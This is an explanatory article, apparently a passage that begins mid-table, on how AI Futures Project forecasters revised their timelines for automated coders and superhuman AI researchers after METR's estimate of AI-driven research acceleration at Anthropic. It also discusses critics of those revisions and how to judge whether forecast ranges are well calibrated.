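| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |
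| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

The move to later dates came mostly from changes to the equations, whereas AI Futures Project explains that the April 2026 revision came mostly from new data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's present doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On an exponential trend, this lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

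### The revision of November 2026

The latest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tentatively attributed about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the AI-driven acceleration that Lifland and colleagues use. That acceleration puts AI's effect on research about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the forecasters had judged this effect to be well behind the scenario.

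The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the total acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models. If 80% of that 1.4-fold acceleration were still due to AI, AI alone would account for only a 1.3-fold acceleration. Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

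Lifland and colleagues used the new figure to filter their simulation runs, keeping only those that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later, because most of the runs that passed the first filter had a steeper rise between May and November. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

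Filtering works well when the observation was reasonably likely under the model. Here, even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given an acceleration this large less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would reach it. Those runs have unusual inputs. If the mistake is in the model's equations instead, those runs match the acceleration for the wrong reason, and their later dates may also be wrong.

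In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are revising their forecasts too quickly. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of their speed-up, which reached 12-fold in October. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much compute or staff they would give up to keep the latest AI, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. These figures come from different companies and questions, but in the simple uplift model the gap would make a difference of about two years. Tadepalli adds that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show how soon AI will match top experts in other fields. Lifland and colleagues give that a 35% to 65% chance before 2028.

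Others accept the direction of the change but not its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and notes that small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot. He recommends plans that work whether or not one arrives that year.

### What revisions show about the ranges

A large revision doesn't prove the earlier range was too narrow. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose that in December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving by the end of 2027, roughly what his range for the easier Automated Coder allows. The chance of that probability later rising to 50% is at most 20%, because 20% × 50% already accounts for the whole 10%. A jump this large should be uncommon,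 but a good forecaster will sometimes make one.

Kokotajlo's 4% looks worse, if METR's estimate is right. Still, a forecaster who makes 25 independent predictions should expect about one result that unlikely.

The direction of revisions can reveal a bias. If forecasters can predict that their next revision will make the date earlier, they should make the change now. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates earlier three times in a row, but if each direction is equally likely, three revisions will all go the same way a quarter of the time. They also share a model and most of their evidence, so their records aren't two independent tests.

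The reason for a revision is more informative. New data can justify a large change even if the old range was reasonable. But under the new model from December 2025, there was only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median. New data on AI's abilities explained just 0.6 years of the five-year shift, and most of the rest came from rethinking the equations, which the forecasters could in principle have done earlier. This is good evidence that the old range allowed too little for structural uncertainty.

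A forecast range that widens over time isn't a sign of failure. In reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that another year of data should reduce uncertainty on average but could easily increase it. If AI progress is slower than expected, more probability moves into the forecast's long tail of late dates, which are more spread out.

The most direct test of a forecaster's intervals is to count how often outcomes fall inside them. Three of Todd's results fell inside his intervals and two fell outside, both because progress was faster than he expected. If these were 80% intervals and the results were independent, a forecaster with perfectly chosen intervals would still miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time. The same acceleration affected several of the results, so they aren't independent. To find out whether their intervals are too narrow, forecasters would need dozens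 of predictions about different quantities, spread over several years, and the arrival of an Automated Coder will test only one.
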